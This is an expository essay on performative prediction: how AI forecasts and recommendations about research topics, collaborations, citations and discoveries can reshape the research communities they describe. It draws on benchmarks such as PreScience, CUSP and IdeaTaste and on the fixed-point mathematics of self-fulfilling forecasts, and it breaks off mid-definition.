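# How AI Predictions About Research Communities Change Those Communities

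## How a forecast can change the people it describes

AI systems now forecast which topics a research field will take up, who will write papers together, which papers others will cite, and which projects will succeed. Researchers and the organizations that fund, hire and review them read these forecasts, so releasing a forecast can change the events it describes. Economists and sociologists have written about this effect in markets, banks and elections since the 1920s. Machine-learning researchers began studying it in 2020 and call it performative prediction.

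Suppose a field publishes 10,000 papers a year, 1,000 of them (10%) on topic A. A tool trained on the field's past papers forecasts that topic A's share will be 12% next year, and the share would indeed reach 12% if the developers kept the forecast private. When they publish it, some undecided doctoral students choose topic A, a few laboratories start planned projects on it early, and a funder opens a call for proposals. Topic A's share that year is 15%.

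These figures are only an illustration, but the task is real. Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PreScience*, built a benchmark (a standard test on which people compare AI systems) out of about 98,000 recent AI papers. In one of its tasks a system has to forecast, for each of 202 topics, how the topic's share of papers changes from one twelve-month period to the next:

Δs(A) = s_next(A) − s_now(A)

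The forecast for topic A was +2 points, and the outcome was +5. Ajith and colleagues intend such forecasts for scientists and policymakers, whose choices determine s_next.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A performative prediction is one whose release changes the outcome it predicts. The term "performative" goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin. As *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) recounts, he used it in 1962 for utterances meant to prompt action, as opposed to sentences that only describe.

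The release of the 12% figure helped topic A grow. The forecast was therefore self-fulfilling, meaning that its release made the predicted outcome, growth, more likely, even though the figure was three points off. The release could also have slowed growth. Readers who take 12% to mean a crowded topic, where a rival will probably publish first, may turn to something else, and the share may end at 9%. In that case the forecast would be self-defeating, because its release made the predicted outcome less likely.

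The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" and explained it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with a parable about a sound bank in 1932, the Last National. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, and depositors who believe it queue to withdraw their savings. The growing queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank really is insolvent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, illustrate a self-defeating prediction with road traffic. A service predicts that a route will be clear, drivers switch to it, and the route fills up.

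Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends on how its readers respond to one another. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits". Depositors who join a bank run are trackers, and drivers who avoid a road because they expect others to take it are hermits. Research has many trackers, who see readers, reviewers and jobs in a growing topic, and many hermits, who see competitors. The same 12% forecast could raise a topic's share in one field and lower it in another, and the developers cannot tell which from the forecast alone.

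Merton's definition was narrower because he required the prophecy to be false at the outset. The forecast for topic A would not qualify, since the topic was going to grow anyway. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) loosens the requirement to beliefs that are "false or arbitrary" and offers a more usable test, which is whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. Suppose the tool had named topic B with the same confidence. If topic B would then have gained the extra 300 papers, the forecast created them. If topic A would have gained them regardless, the 12% was too low.

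The year-end count looks the same whether the forecast caused the growth or only anticipated it, and this is the main practical difficulty in studying these effects. Merton warned that the prophet will point to what happened as proof that he was right all along. A developer who reports that the tool forecast growth and that topic A then grew is doing the same, probably in good faith. Biggs's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires that at least some of the people involved make this kind of mistake, believing that the prophecy merely reflected reality. Performative prediction has no such requirement, so it also covers a researcher who adds to topic A's share by joining because she knows the forecast will draw a crowd.

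### Private and public predictions

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguishes private predictions, which don't influence events, from public ones, which can. The tool's 12% was correct as a private prediction but became wrong when it was made public. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the worry behind this distinction to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself by causing economic activity. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that, under fairly mild conditions, some public forecast does come true after people have read it. But a forecast that topic A will take up half the field might come true by drawing researchers away from other topics. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that forecasts that stay valid after release are always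 achievable but not always desirable.

A forecast is public in this sense if someone acts on it, however few people see it. For example, the 12% forecast is public if the tool's developers send it to a single programme manager at a funding agency and she moves money because of it.

Private forecasts of research are rare because people mostly make forecasts to use them. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) describes forecasts that are nearly private. Gracia drew up lists of twenty biomedical topics that he expects to grow and released only their cryptographic fingerprints, short codes that prove a list existed on a given date without revealing its contents. He will open the lists in early 2029 and early 2030. His aim is to stop forecasters from rewriting their lists afterwards, but sealing them also stops researchers from acting on them. Gracia has openly named two other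 rising topics, lactylation (a chemical modification of proteins) and cardiovascular-kidney-metabolic syndrome, so biologists can already consider those when choosing projects.

Backtests, like private forecasts, measure how well a forecaster predicts a community that has not read its output. In a backtest, developers score the forecaster on past events that it did not see in training and could not have influenced. The community that exists after release will be different because its members can read the forecasts.

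### Why a research community is an unusual target

Many of the standard examples of performative prediction involve people who never see the forecast about them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses hospital models that estimate a patient's risk of returning soon after discharge. Staff use the estimate to arrange follow-up care, and the patient need not know that the model exists. Researchers, by contrast, read forecasts about themselves and have the professional skill to assess them. For example, the AI researchers whose papers make up *PreScience* work in the same field as the people who built it.

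Researchers compete for credit, which goes mostly to whoever publishes a discovery first, so a forecast that a result is near gives one group a reason to hurry and another a reason to give up. Researchers also compete for funding, and a grant for one topic usually comes out of a budget that could have paid for another. A forecast about one topic can therefore change the prospects of topics it does not mention.

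A forecast can also change the data it is based on, because that data is the community's own output. Kris Willis, a former official at the US National Institutes of Health, helped develop a method for predicting biomedical breakthroughs. According to Willis in *Making Our Own Luck*, the method groups papers into about 50,000 topics and looks for a burst of new papers, an influx of papers from other topics and a high influence per paper. Willis attributes this pattern to scientists' wish to share in a major discovery, for which they risk their reputations by changing direction. The method therefore detects researchers moving into a topic. If forecasters publish a list of such topics, some researchers will move to them, which strengthens the signal whether or not a discovery is any closer.

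### Three routes of influence

A forecast changes a field most directly when individual researchers use it to choose their topics. Developers often intend this. *FutureGen* (2025), which generates suggestions for future work from scientific articles, offers long-term research trajectories to help early-career researchers find high-impact topics. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that established scientists already use AI to weigh competing directions and decide which costly experiments to prioritize. No single choice matters much, but in the topic A case, 300 additional papers would raise the share from 12% to 15%. That is a modest number of decisions in a field of that size, provided that they all lean the same way.

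**Gatekeepers.** Funders, hiring committees and reviewers can also act on forecasts, and their decisions bind other people. Clauset, Larremore and Sinatra (2017) observed in *Data-driven predictions in the science of science* that individual scientists, publishers, funding agencies and hiring committees all want to predict discoveries. Tools for gatekeepers now exist. NIH has an AI system that scans more than 35 million publications for topics likely to produce a breakthrough within two to twelve years, and it posts examples of predicted breakthroughs on a public website. Amy Nelson presented Futuremetric at the Research Impact Summit session *Predicting Impact* (2026). It is intended for use in evaluation and forecasts whether a piece of research may influence policy guidelines or patents.

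A single gatekeeper can make a forecast come true by acting on it. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares two applicants. One wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers, and has no dataset, agreed measures or partner. The other wants to study an English-language system and has all three. A panel can reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if readiness keeps deciding who gets funded, the less-spoken language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. A model that forecasts project success would presumably rank the two applicants in the same order, and its forecast would be accurate. The rejected applicant might never learn that a forecast existed. Effects like this, on people who did not see the forecast, are called spillovers.

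Willis is more optimistic, and proposes that funders test their response by experiment. They would list the topics that showed a breakthrough signal over six years, about 30 in biomedicine, and choose half at random. They would support those for a decade at around $300 million a year, then count the breakthroughs in each half. This would be a clean test of the funding's effect but a less clean test of the forecast, because researchers could flock to the unfunded topics too if the full list got out. A reader of Willis's essay added that any signal used to direct funding becomes a target for manipulation. Groups that want the money can cite one another and rush out papers until their topic shows the signal.

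The changed literature becomes training data for the next forecast. Survey authors describe performative prediction as a repeating cycle, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives its two steps: developers fit a model, then deploying the model changes the distribution of the data. Suppose the topic A tool extends the latest trend. If nobody had read its first forecast, it would have recorded a rise from 10% to 12% and forecast 14% for the following year. Because people did read it, the tool records a rise from 10% to 15% and forecasts 20%. Readers respond to the new forecast, and the cycle repeats. Ajith and colleagues designed *PreScience* so that anyone can refresh it with newly posted papers by giving their scripts a date range and a list of subject categories. Refreshing helps keep the benchmark current, but the new dataset would also include any papers that earlier forecasts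 had influenced, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest.

Missing papers are even harder to notice. Fybish and Susnjak point out that when a bank uses a model's predictions to decide on loans, its later data can cover only the loans it approved, so nobody finds out whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Similarly, a project that loses its grant because of a low forecast produces no papers, so a later model has no data that could show the forecast was wrong.

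A forecast can affect topic choice, funding and hiring over different timescales. A student can change topic within a month, a funding programme takes a year or more to affect published papers, and a hiring decision shapes a department's work for decades. An evaluation covering the first few months after a forecast's release will mostly detect changes in topic choice.

### Forecasts about people and forecasts about nature

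Many of the best-known forecasts in science are not about scientists. AlphaFold2, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. According to *Najvažnija primjena AI-ja je u znanstvenim istraživanjima*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, it covers nearly all of the roughly 200 million proteins that researchers have identified. A biologist who has a plausible structure will run different experiments from one who doesn't, but the prediction does not change how the protein folds. Merton used Halley's comet to make the same contrast, since predictions of its return do not affect its orbit.

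A laboratory can check a predicted protein structure by measuring the protein, whose shape doesn't depend on who has read the prediction. A forecast of topic A's share of papers can't be checked this way, because its readers include the researchers it describes, and reading it may change what they write about. A developer could also reduce the forecast's error by persuading researchers to write more or fewer papers on topic A, though persuasion can't correct a wrong protein structure.

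Some forecasts depend on both facts of nature and human decisions. Whether a drug works is a fact about nature, but whether someone will have shown that it works by 2029 also depends on who runs the trial and who pays for it. Forecasts of breakthroughs within a span of years are of this mixed type, and their dates are the more performative part, meaning the part the forecast can more easily influence. A forecast's subject matter doesn't reliably show whether it is performative. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* counts climate forecasts as performative because they shape policies that affect later weather. A better test is whether human decisions made after the forecast is released can affect the outcome.

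### Forecasts and recommendations

A forecast, such as "topic A will reach 12%", is a claim about what will happen that events can prove wrong, while a recommendation, such as "you should work on topic A", is advice that events cannot refute in the same way. Both can have a steering effect, which is any change in what people do that an AI system's forecast or recommendation causes, intended or not. For example, a student who wants citations may see a forecast that topic A will grow and decide to work on it without being advised to. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the deployment of a predictive model as an intervention in its own right, like giving a treatment in a medical trial.

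The same system often produces both forecasts and suggestions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a video platform that predicts which videos a visitor will like and displays those prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch them. A tool that ranks papers by the chance that a researcher will read them works in the same way. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) trains a model to write research proposals that match future research, so its output looks like a suggestion even though the model is trained to forecast.

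Forecasts and recommenders can still steer researchers differently. A public forecast gives every reader the same number, so those who follow it will all lean in one direction. A recommender can send a hundred researchers to a hundred different topics, or all of them to one, depending on how its developers built it. The developers also choose the recommender's goal, whereas readers of a forecast bring their own.

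Some forecasts are meant to change what they predict. Hospitals, for example, forecast readmissions in order to prevent them. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* treats such models as estimates of the risk that patients would face if the hospital did not use the model. The developers of the topic A tool could similarly label their 12% as the share to expect if nobody responds. The label would make the number correct, but readers would still respond to the forecast.

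## What AI systems forecast and recommend to researchers, and how well

AI systems can now recommend co-authors, earlier work to read, research questions and methods, and forecast how many citations a paper will receive. In the AI institute Ai2's February 2026 announcement of *PreScience*, Ajith and colleagues linked its tasks to such tools, including co-author recommenders and systems that propose promising directions. The accuracy of these systems matters because researchers can act on a poor forecast as readily as on a good one, and its errors then influence the field's direction.

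### Papers, co-authors and topics

*PreScience* lets systems learn from papers posted between October 2023 and September 2024, and Ajith and colleagues score them on papers from the following twelve months. The dataset also includes about 400,000 other papers, which are the authors' earlier work and the works they cite. Author statistics for each paper use only data up to its date, so that systems don't see later information.

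The first version of the benchmark had four tasks and the newest has seven. For each task, the table compares a simple method with the best system that Ajith and colleagues tried.

| Forecast | Measure (perfect score) | Simple method | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper's title and abstract, given the main works it builds on | Similarity to the real ones (10) | 4.31, by submitting one of those works | 5.86 |
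| Co-authors, given the first author | nDCG (1) | 0.40, by counting past joint papers | 0.49 |
| The main works a given team will build on | nDCG (1) | 0.10, by counting the team's past citations | 0.15 |
| Earlier papers that others will build on together with a given paper | nDCG (1) | 0.30, by similarity to the paper's references | 0.38 |
| Citations in the first twelve months | Correlation (1) | 0.36, from author and reference statistics | 0.44 |
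| Change in each topic's share of papers | R² (1) | 0.15, by extending the trend | 0.17 |
| Change in the share of papers that combine two topics | R² (1) | 0.19, by extending the trend | 0.19 |

nDCG scores a ranked list higher when the right answers are closer to the top. R² is 0 for a forecaster who predicts the true average change for every topic, and negative for one who does worse.

The first row makes the systems look better at forecasting than they are, because each system is given the works that the real team chose to build on, and those already contain a large part of the idea. A language model rates each forecast abstract from 1 to 10, where 10 is a paraphrase of the real one. In one case, an agent built on GPT-5 received the references of a paper about detecting questions that a language model can't answer. It scored 9 for proposing almost the same method as the real paper, which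 uses a direction in the model's internal activity that marks unanswerable questions. Submitting one of the given works unchanged scores 4.31, and the best system scores about a point and a half higher.

Counting past joint papers predicts co-authors fairly well because researchers tend to write with the same colleagues again. The basic methods had a success rate close to zero on first-time collaborations, so a co-author recommender built this way would mostly name people the researcher already works with. Citation forecasts have a similar weakness, since highly cited papers, which funders most want to find, were harder to predict than ordinary ones.

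Topic trends are the task closest to the forecast for topic A. Ajith and colleagues tried only simple statistical rules on it, and the best of them, which uses the citation records of each topic's authors, barely improved on extending the trend. Another rule adds up the citations that each topic's papers have collected. Its forecasts had the highest correlation with the real changes (0.61) but an R² of −2.37, so it ordered the topics fairly well and got the size of the changes badly wrong. A student who wants to know which topics are rising could learn something from it. A funder who set a budget by its numbers would be misled. (One of the 202 topics is performative prediction.)

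### Discoveries

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* introduces CUSP, a set of 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. The advances span eight disciplines and come mostly from leading journals and widely read AI papers. Each question asks a model to predict whether an advance will happen by a given date, predict when it will happen, choose which of four technical approaches will succeed, or propose an approach in its own words.

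CUSP tested six models on advances that postdate each model's training data. The best model, GPT-5.4, chose the right approach from a list 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. No model correctly predicted whether an advance would happen more than 53% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. When GPT-5.4 had to write out an approach itself, graders gave it about 5 out of 10. Its approaches were usually feasible but scored only 3.3 for similarity to the one that worked.

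One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a class of opioid compounds can strengthen the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the dangerous side effects. GPT-5.4 predicted that they would not, and gave November 2029 as the likely date. The result appeared in December 2025.

All six models predicted dates that were too late, with median errors from four months to more than two years, partly because CUSP contains only advances that had appeared by March 2026. A forecaster who sensibly allows for later dates will therefore be late on average. Always guessing the average date of the test events beat every model, but nobody could have known that average in advance. Better evidence comes from a question, written before the answer was known, about when an AI system would pass 83% on a test of computer use. All the models predicted a date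 later than the actual one, May 2026, but this is a single case.

The models scored higher when they could search the web for documents from before the cutoff, but they mostly stayed well below their scores with an unrestricted search. People did better than GPT-4o on the same evidence, scoring 73% against 52.5% on whether an advance would happen and 67% against 40% on the choice of approach. I would put little weight on that comparison for current models, because GPT-4o is one of the oldest models in the test. The human participants also answered after the events had happened, and the CUSP team could only ask them to skip any they recognized.

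A yes/no forecast that is right half the time carries almost no information, so a funder who follows it is acting on what Biggs would call an arbitrary belief. The funder could still make the forecast come true by rejecting the projects marked "no". The CUSP team warns that forecasts that date advances too late may delay investment in fast-moving areas. That delay would help the late dates come true.

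### Proposals trained to resemble later papers

Developers can also train a model to write the research plans that a field will later carry out. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* describes a system trained on papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2024. For each paper, a language model wrote the question that the researchers might have started from, without revealing their answer. It then picked up to five cited works that had probably inspired them and reconstructed the proposal they could have written before doing the work. The developers trained smaller models to reason step by step from the question and the cited works to the proposal.

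They tested the result against papers from 2025 with a measure called the Future Alignment Score:

FAS(P) = max s(P, p), taken over the ten later papers p closest to proposal P

A language model rated how well each proposal matched a paper. Training raised the largest proposal-writing model's score from 63.0 to 69.7, a gain of 10.6%, and the two smaller models gained about 5%. Graduate students with reviewing experience also compared 60 of the proposals with ones reconstructed from published papers. They preferred the model's proposal in 25 cases and the reconstructed one in 25, with 10 ties.

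The score favours crowded topics even when two proposals are equally good. Suppose each paper on a proposal's topic has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching it closely. If topic A has 1,200 papers next year, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. If topic B has 100 papers, it is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. The developers used the best match instead of the average so that generic proposals would not win. This helps, but crowded topics still have an advantage. The developers acknowledge that models optimized purely for the score would "in equilibrium be drawn toward mainstream directions".

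The field could have developed in many ways after 2024, and the 2025 proceedings record only one of them. A model trained and scored against those proceedings gets no credit for proposing a good direction that nobody took, so it learns to treat the path the field took as the right answer. In a test, this bias affects only the score, but once researchers use the model, it affects the advice they get. If several hundred researchers work from its proposals, and developers train and score the next version on the resulting papers, the score could rise even if the proposals were no better. Meanwhile, the neglected directions would lose researchers who might have shown that they were worth pursuing.

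The developers consider the score suitable for assistants that help with incremental research, but not as the only goal for systems meant to find unconventional ideas. They recommend combining it with a goal that rewards novelty or diversity. That would make the proposals more varied, although someone would still have to decide how much alignment to give up for that variety.

### How varied the generated ideas are

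Ajith and colleagues simulated a literature in which models made all the choices, covering the twelve months from October 2024. For each simulated day, their program drew the number of papers to produce, about 250 on average. For each paper, it assembled a team, selected earlier works for the team to build on, and had GPT-5 write a title and abstract. The new papers joined the literature, where later teams could build on them. The researchers ran the simulation six times, which took about half a million calls to GPT-5.

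The simulated papers were less diverse than real papers from the same months, and they became less novel over the year. This loss of novelty largely disappeared when Ajith and colleagues compared the papers only with literature from before the simulation. The simulated papers were therefore growing more like one another, not more like older work, because the simulation drew on each day's papers to generate the next day's.

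The teams and the selected references were more diverse than the real ones, so the narrowing arose when GPT-5 generated ideas from them. The simulation is also crude. For instance, it has no conference deadlines, so its mix of topics lacks the seasonal swings of real research, and it has no researchers who could notice that a topic had become crowded and leave it. It shows what these models produce when their output is fed back to them without human correction, but it doesn't forecast what a community using them would do.

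Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, looked for the same narrowing across science. They generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. They combined five language models with five set-ups, which ranged from a single prompt to groups of agents that debate or compete. Each run started from five related papers, and every set-up except the single prompt could search for more. The instructions asked for novel ideas, in one case ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

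Tang and Yang converted ideas and papers into numerical representations of their meaning, in which similar texts lie close together, and reported four findings:

- **Concentration.** The average distance between AI-generated ideas in the same area was 0.554, against 0.599 for human papers, or 7.5% less.
- **Closeness to the starting literature.** The ideas lay 0.322 from the papers that the models started with. Later human papers that cited those starting papers lay 0.410 away.
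- **Match with later work.** The ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords that were most common in their field the following year, and the later human papers covered 36.5%.
- **Impact.** Judged by the citations of the most similar human papers, the ideas scored 0.387, against 0.492 for the later human papers.

The distance results are the most convincing because they held for every model and set-up, and the gap in closeness to the starting papers appeared in all twelve fields. The impact result is weaker. Tang and Yang scored the human papers on their own citations but the ideas on their neighbours' citations, which are only weakly correlated with a paper's own (0.155). GPT-5.4 also matched the human papers on impact, at 0.472 against 0.464. But its ideas were the most concentrated of the five models' and covered only about half as many of the next year's common keywords as the human papers did.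 A model that places its ideas in well-cited areas may appeal to an individual researcher and still narrow the field if many people use it.

About 90% of the ideas included a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% posed a research question that those papers did not. Sociology and business had more new questions than engineering and the natural sciences. A community that relied on such tools might therefore keep working on its current questions for longer, even while its methods changed quickly.

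The low match with later work may arise because models see promising directions that people have missed. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *IdeaTaste*. They gave agents built on six language models the literature of four areas of AI and computing up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared them with papers from 2026. The proposals matched the 2026 papers about 26% as well as those papers matched one another in the works they cited, and 18% as well in their ideas.

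The agents proposed the same problems as researchers much more often than the same solutions. In the field of machine learning systems, 28% of the 2026 papers shared a problem with another 2026 paper. Proposals from Llama 4 Scout, the best-matching model, shared a problem with 7% to 12% of the papers and an approach with about 1%. As the agents wrote more proposals, the match levelled off far below the human level, even when there were as many proposals as papers.

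The human level is an inexact standard, because people writing in mid-2026 could read work from early 2026 that the agents could not. The agents also ran mostly on small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones might do better. But the two models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the four newer ones, even though the newer ones might have seen some of the 2026 papers in training.

Eleven reviewers then assessed 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. They rated the proposals only slightly lower for presentation (58 against 62.5 out of 100) but much lower for expected success (50 against 71). The gap in expected success was widest for proposals that resembled no 2026 paper, which suggests that most of these were weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities. However, the reviewers judged only written plans, and nobody carried out the proposed work.

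One experiment in *IdeaTaste* resembles the release of a topic forecast. Zhong and colleagues gave some agents a list of the most common tasks and methods in their area, with the share of 2025 papers devoted to each, which a human reader might use to avoid crowded topics. In automated research, agents with the list covered 39 different tasks and agents without it covered 36. Agents that had assigned topics and could read one another's earlier proposals covered 192, close to the 200 covered by the 2026 papers. Information about crowding spread the agents out much less than assigning them different starting points did. The agents that saw the list were neither clear trackers nor clear hermits, so they are a doubtful stand-in for researchers reading the same figures.

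### What a backtest cannot measure

These scores come from backtests or similar tests, so the researchers had made their choices before they could read the output.

Let ŷ be the forecast, y₀ the outcome if nobody reads it, and R(ŷ) the outcome if the developers publish it. R is called the response function, since it describes how the community responds to each possible forecast. Three quantities then come apart:

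- error in a backtest = |ŷ − y₀|
- error after release = |ŷ − R(ŷ)|
- steering effect = R(ŷ) − y₀

For topic A, ŷ and y₀ are both 12% and R(ŷ) is 15%, so the backtest error is zero, and the error after release and the steering effect are both three points. In a second field with the same history and forecast, releasing the forecast lowers the share to 9%, so the steering effect is minus three points. The backtest error is still zero, and any other score computed from the backtest would also be the same for both fields. A larger benchmark or a better measure of similarity would not help, because the backtest lacks R, and past data contain no responses to a forecast that nobody had read.

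Scoring forecasts on events that have not happened yet ensures that a model has not seen the answers. The CUSP team has written questions whose answers will arrive later, and Zhong and colleagues intend to compare new proposals with each year's papers. But if researchers read the output in the meantime, the score will depend on R(ŷ), and y₀ will remain unknown. Scores could then rise because the models had become better at anticipating researchers or because researchers had begun to follow the models' suggestions.

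The two explanations will become harder to separate as more researchers use these tools. Reviewers in the *IdeaTaste* study guessed that real 2026 papers were AI-generated 39% of the time. They may simply have guessed badly, but some of those papers probably did draw on AI suggestions, and no record shows which ones. Measuring a steering effect requires both y₀ and R(ŷ) for the same period, but only one of them can be observed. The usual substitute is to compare researchers who see the forecast with similar researchers who do not, and use the difference to estimate what the forecast changed.

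## The mathematics of forecasts that change their target

Even without such measurements, we can work out mathematically how different response functions would affect a field. Economists took up the problem of forecasts that change their targets after Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that it had no solution. Many of his contemporaries were eager to apply new statistical methods to the economy, but he thought statistics and economic theory alone could not produce a forecast that stayed accurate once it was published. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, he thought this difficulty affected predictions about the social world in general and set them apart from predictions about nature.

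Correcting a forecast for readers' response can change that response again. Developers who learn that publishing 12% leads to 15% could publish 15% instead, but readers would respond to that too, and the share might end at 17%. Publishing 17% might lead to 18%, and so on. Morgenstern would be right if no published forecast could match the outcome it produces. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, argued that in principle one can.

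### A forecast that comes true after publication

Suppose the outcome y lies between 0 and 1, as a topic's share does, and R is continuous, so a very small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Then at least one forecast is a fixed point, meaning that ŷ = R(ŷ).

The proof needs only one new quantity, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast:

g(ŷ) = R(ŷ) − ŷ

If the developers forecast 0, the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, so g(0) ≥ 0. If they forecast 1, the outcome cannot be higher, so g(1) ≤ 0. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero at some point. At that point R(ŷ) = ŷ, and the forecast comes true even after everyone has read it.

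Simon's version of the argument uses a square with the forecast on the horizontal axis, the outcome on the vertical axis, and a diagonal where the two are equal. Any continuous curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, so at least one forecast equals the outcome it produces. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to many outcomes at once, such as the 202 topic shares in *PreScience*.

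The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists but gives no way to find it. Palacio-Vera objects that the forecasters would have to know R, including how far their readers will believe them, and that they may never learn this even if the correct forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, asked whether a correct forecast also exists in a model of markets under uncertainty, where it has to be statistically correct. He found that such a forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

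Continuity can fail simply because gatekeepers use cut-offs. Suppose a funder supports a topic only if its forecast share is 12% or less, regarding such topics as neglected. The topic reaches a 15% share with support and 9% without it. Then no single forecast is right, because every forecast up to 12% leads to 15% and every higher forecast leads to 9%.

### Three ways a field could respond

Even when a fixed point exists, a developer may not reach it. The simplest way to update a forecast is to publish last year's outcome as this year's forecast, so that each new ŷ equals the previous R(ŷ). The table shows the results for three invented responses. The threshold response appears twice, with starting forecasts two points apart.

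| Response | Forecast in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | 12.0% | 14.4% | 16.1% | 17.3% | 18.1% | 20% |
| Avoidance of crowds | 10.0% | 18.0% | 8.4% | 19.9% | 6.1% | Alternates between 0% and 30% |
| Threshold, starting at 14% | 14% | 13% | 11% | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| Threshold, starting at 16% | 16% | 17% | 19% | 23% | 31% | 45% |

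**Bandwagon.** Here R(ŷ) = 0.06 + 0.7ŷ. Six percentage points of topic A's share do not depend on the forecast, and each further point in the forecast adds 0.7 points. The fixed point is 0.06 / (1 − 0.7) = 0.20. The forecast starts 8 points below it, and the gap shrinks by 30% a year.

Suppose that topic A would have stayed at 12% if nobody had published a forecast. In the first year, the error after release and the steering effect are both 2.4 points. As the forecasts climb, the error falls towards zero and the steering effect rises towards 8 points. A developer who tracked only the error would think the tool was improving every year, even though its forecasts had caused two-fifths of the topic's eventual size. The fixed point also depends on how many readers follow the forecast. If only half as many did, so that R(ŷ) = 0.06 + 0.35ŷ, the fixed point would be about 9%.

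Suppose researchers avoid crowded topics, so that a forecast ŷ of a topic's share of the field leads to an actual share of R(ŷ) = 0.30 − 1.2ŷ, with a floor at zero. The correct forecast is 0.30 / 2.2, or 13.6%, but the yearly updates never reach it. A forecast of 10% makes the topic look empty, so researchers move in and its share rises to 18%. The developers then publish 18% as the next forecast, which discourages researchers, and the share drops to 8.4%. Each swing is 1.2 times as large as the one before. By the ninth year the forecast is zero, and after that the topic's share alternates between zero and 30%.

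The slope of R at the fixed point determines which of these two patterns occurs. If the slope is between −1 and 1, repeated updates that start close enough to the fixed point will converge on it, and if the slope is outside that range, they will move away. Slower updating can make the forecasts converge in the avoidance case. If the developers forecast the average of all past outcomes instead of the latest one, the sequence becomes 10%, 18%, 13.2%, 13.5%, 13.6%. Palacio-Vera finds a similar effect when readers adjust their expectations more slowly. In a group made up only of hermits, who avoid crowds, the oscillations never die out if people fully correct their expectations after each error, but they fade if people correct them only in part.

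A developer could also calculate the fixed point directly. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses responses of this straight-line form and shows that two updates are enough to calculate the slope. The forecasts 10%, 18% and 8.4% differ by +8 and then −9.6 points, so the slope is −9.6 / 8 = −1.2. The fixed part of the response is then 0.18 + 1.2 × 0.10 = 0.30, and the correct forecast is 0.30 / 2.2, or about 13.6%. This method requires the field to respond in the same way both times. Suppose an unrelated cause, such as a new dataset, raises the fixed part from 0.30 to 0.32 in the second year. The third figure is then 10.4%, and the calculated slope is −0.95. The developers would expect the swings to fade when they will actually grow.

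**Threshold.** Some topics need a critical mass before they have workshops, qualified reviewers and jobs. Suppose R is 0.05 for any forecast up to 10%, rises by two points for each point of forecast until it reaches 0.45 at a forecast of 30%, and stays flat after that. This response has three fixed points, at 5%, 15% and 45%. A published forecast of exactly 15% comes true, but the slope there is 2, so any small miss grows. A tool that starts at 14% ends up forecasting 5%, one that starts at 16% ends up forecasting 45%, and from then on both are exactly right every year.

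So the same field could develop in three different ways, each of which would confirm its forecast. Neither accuracy nor a record of past successes gives the developers a reason to prefer one of the three. Palacio-Vera describes an extreme version in which everyone is a tracker and follows the crowd. Any forecast then comes true if people fully believe it. If they only partly believe it, a forecaster who knows how much they believe it can mislead them while privately predicting the outcome correctly. In Palacio-Vera's example, the outcome will be half of whatever the forecaster announces. The forecaster knows this, announces 7/8, and correctly expects 7/16.

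### From one number to a trained model

Real tools make many predictions at once, and their developers retrain a model instead of copying last year's share. In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues introduced a framework for this case, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner presented a simplified version.

A model takes in features x, such as a paper's authors, references and topic, and predicts an outcome y, such as its citations after a year. Each pair z = (x, y) is one example. The parameters θ are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The loss ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the model with parameters θ predicts example z, and the risk is its average over a population of examples D:

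Risk(θ, D) = average of ℓ(θ; z) over examples z drawn from D

Ordinary machine learning treats D as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues replaced it with a distribution map D(θ), the population of examples that arises after developers release the model with parameters θ. For a citation forecaster, D(θ) consists of the papers that researchers write and the citations those papers receive when people can read its forecasts. Some researchers would write different papers if the developers released a different model. The economists of 1954 allowed only the outcome to respond to the forecast, but here the features can change too. For example, an author who learns that the model predicts more citations for papers with long reference lists can lengthen hers.

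The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the population responds. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

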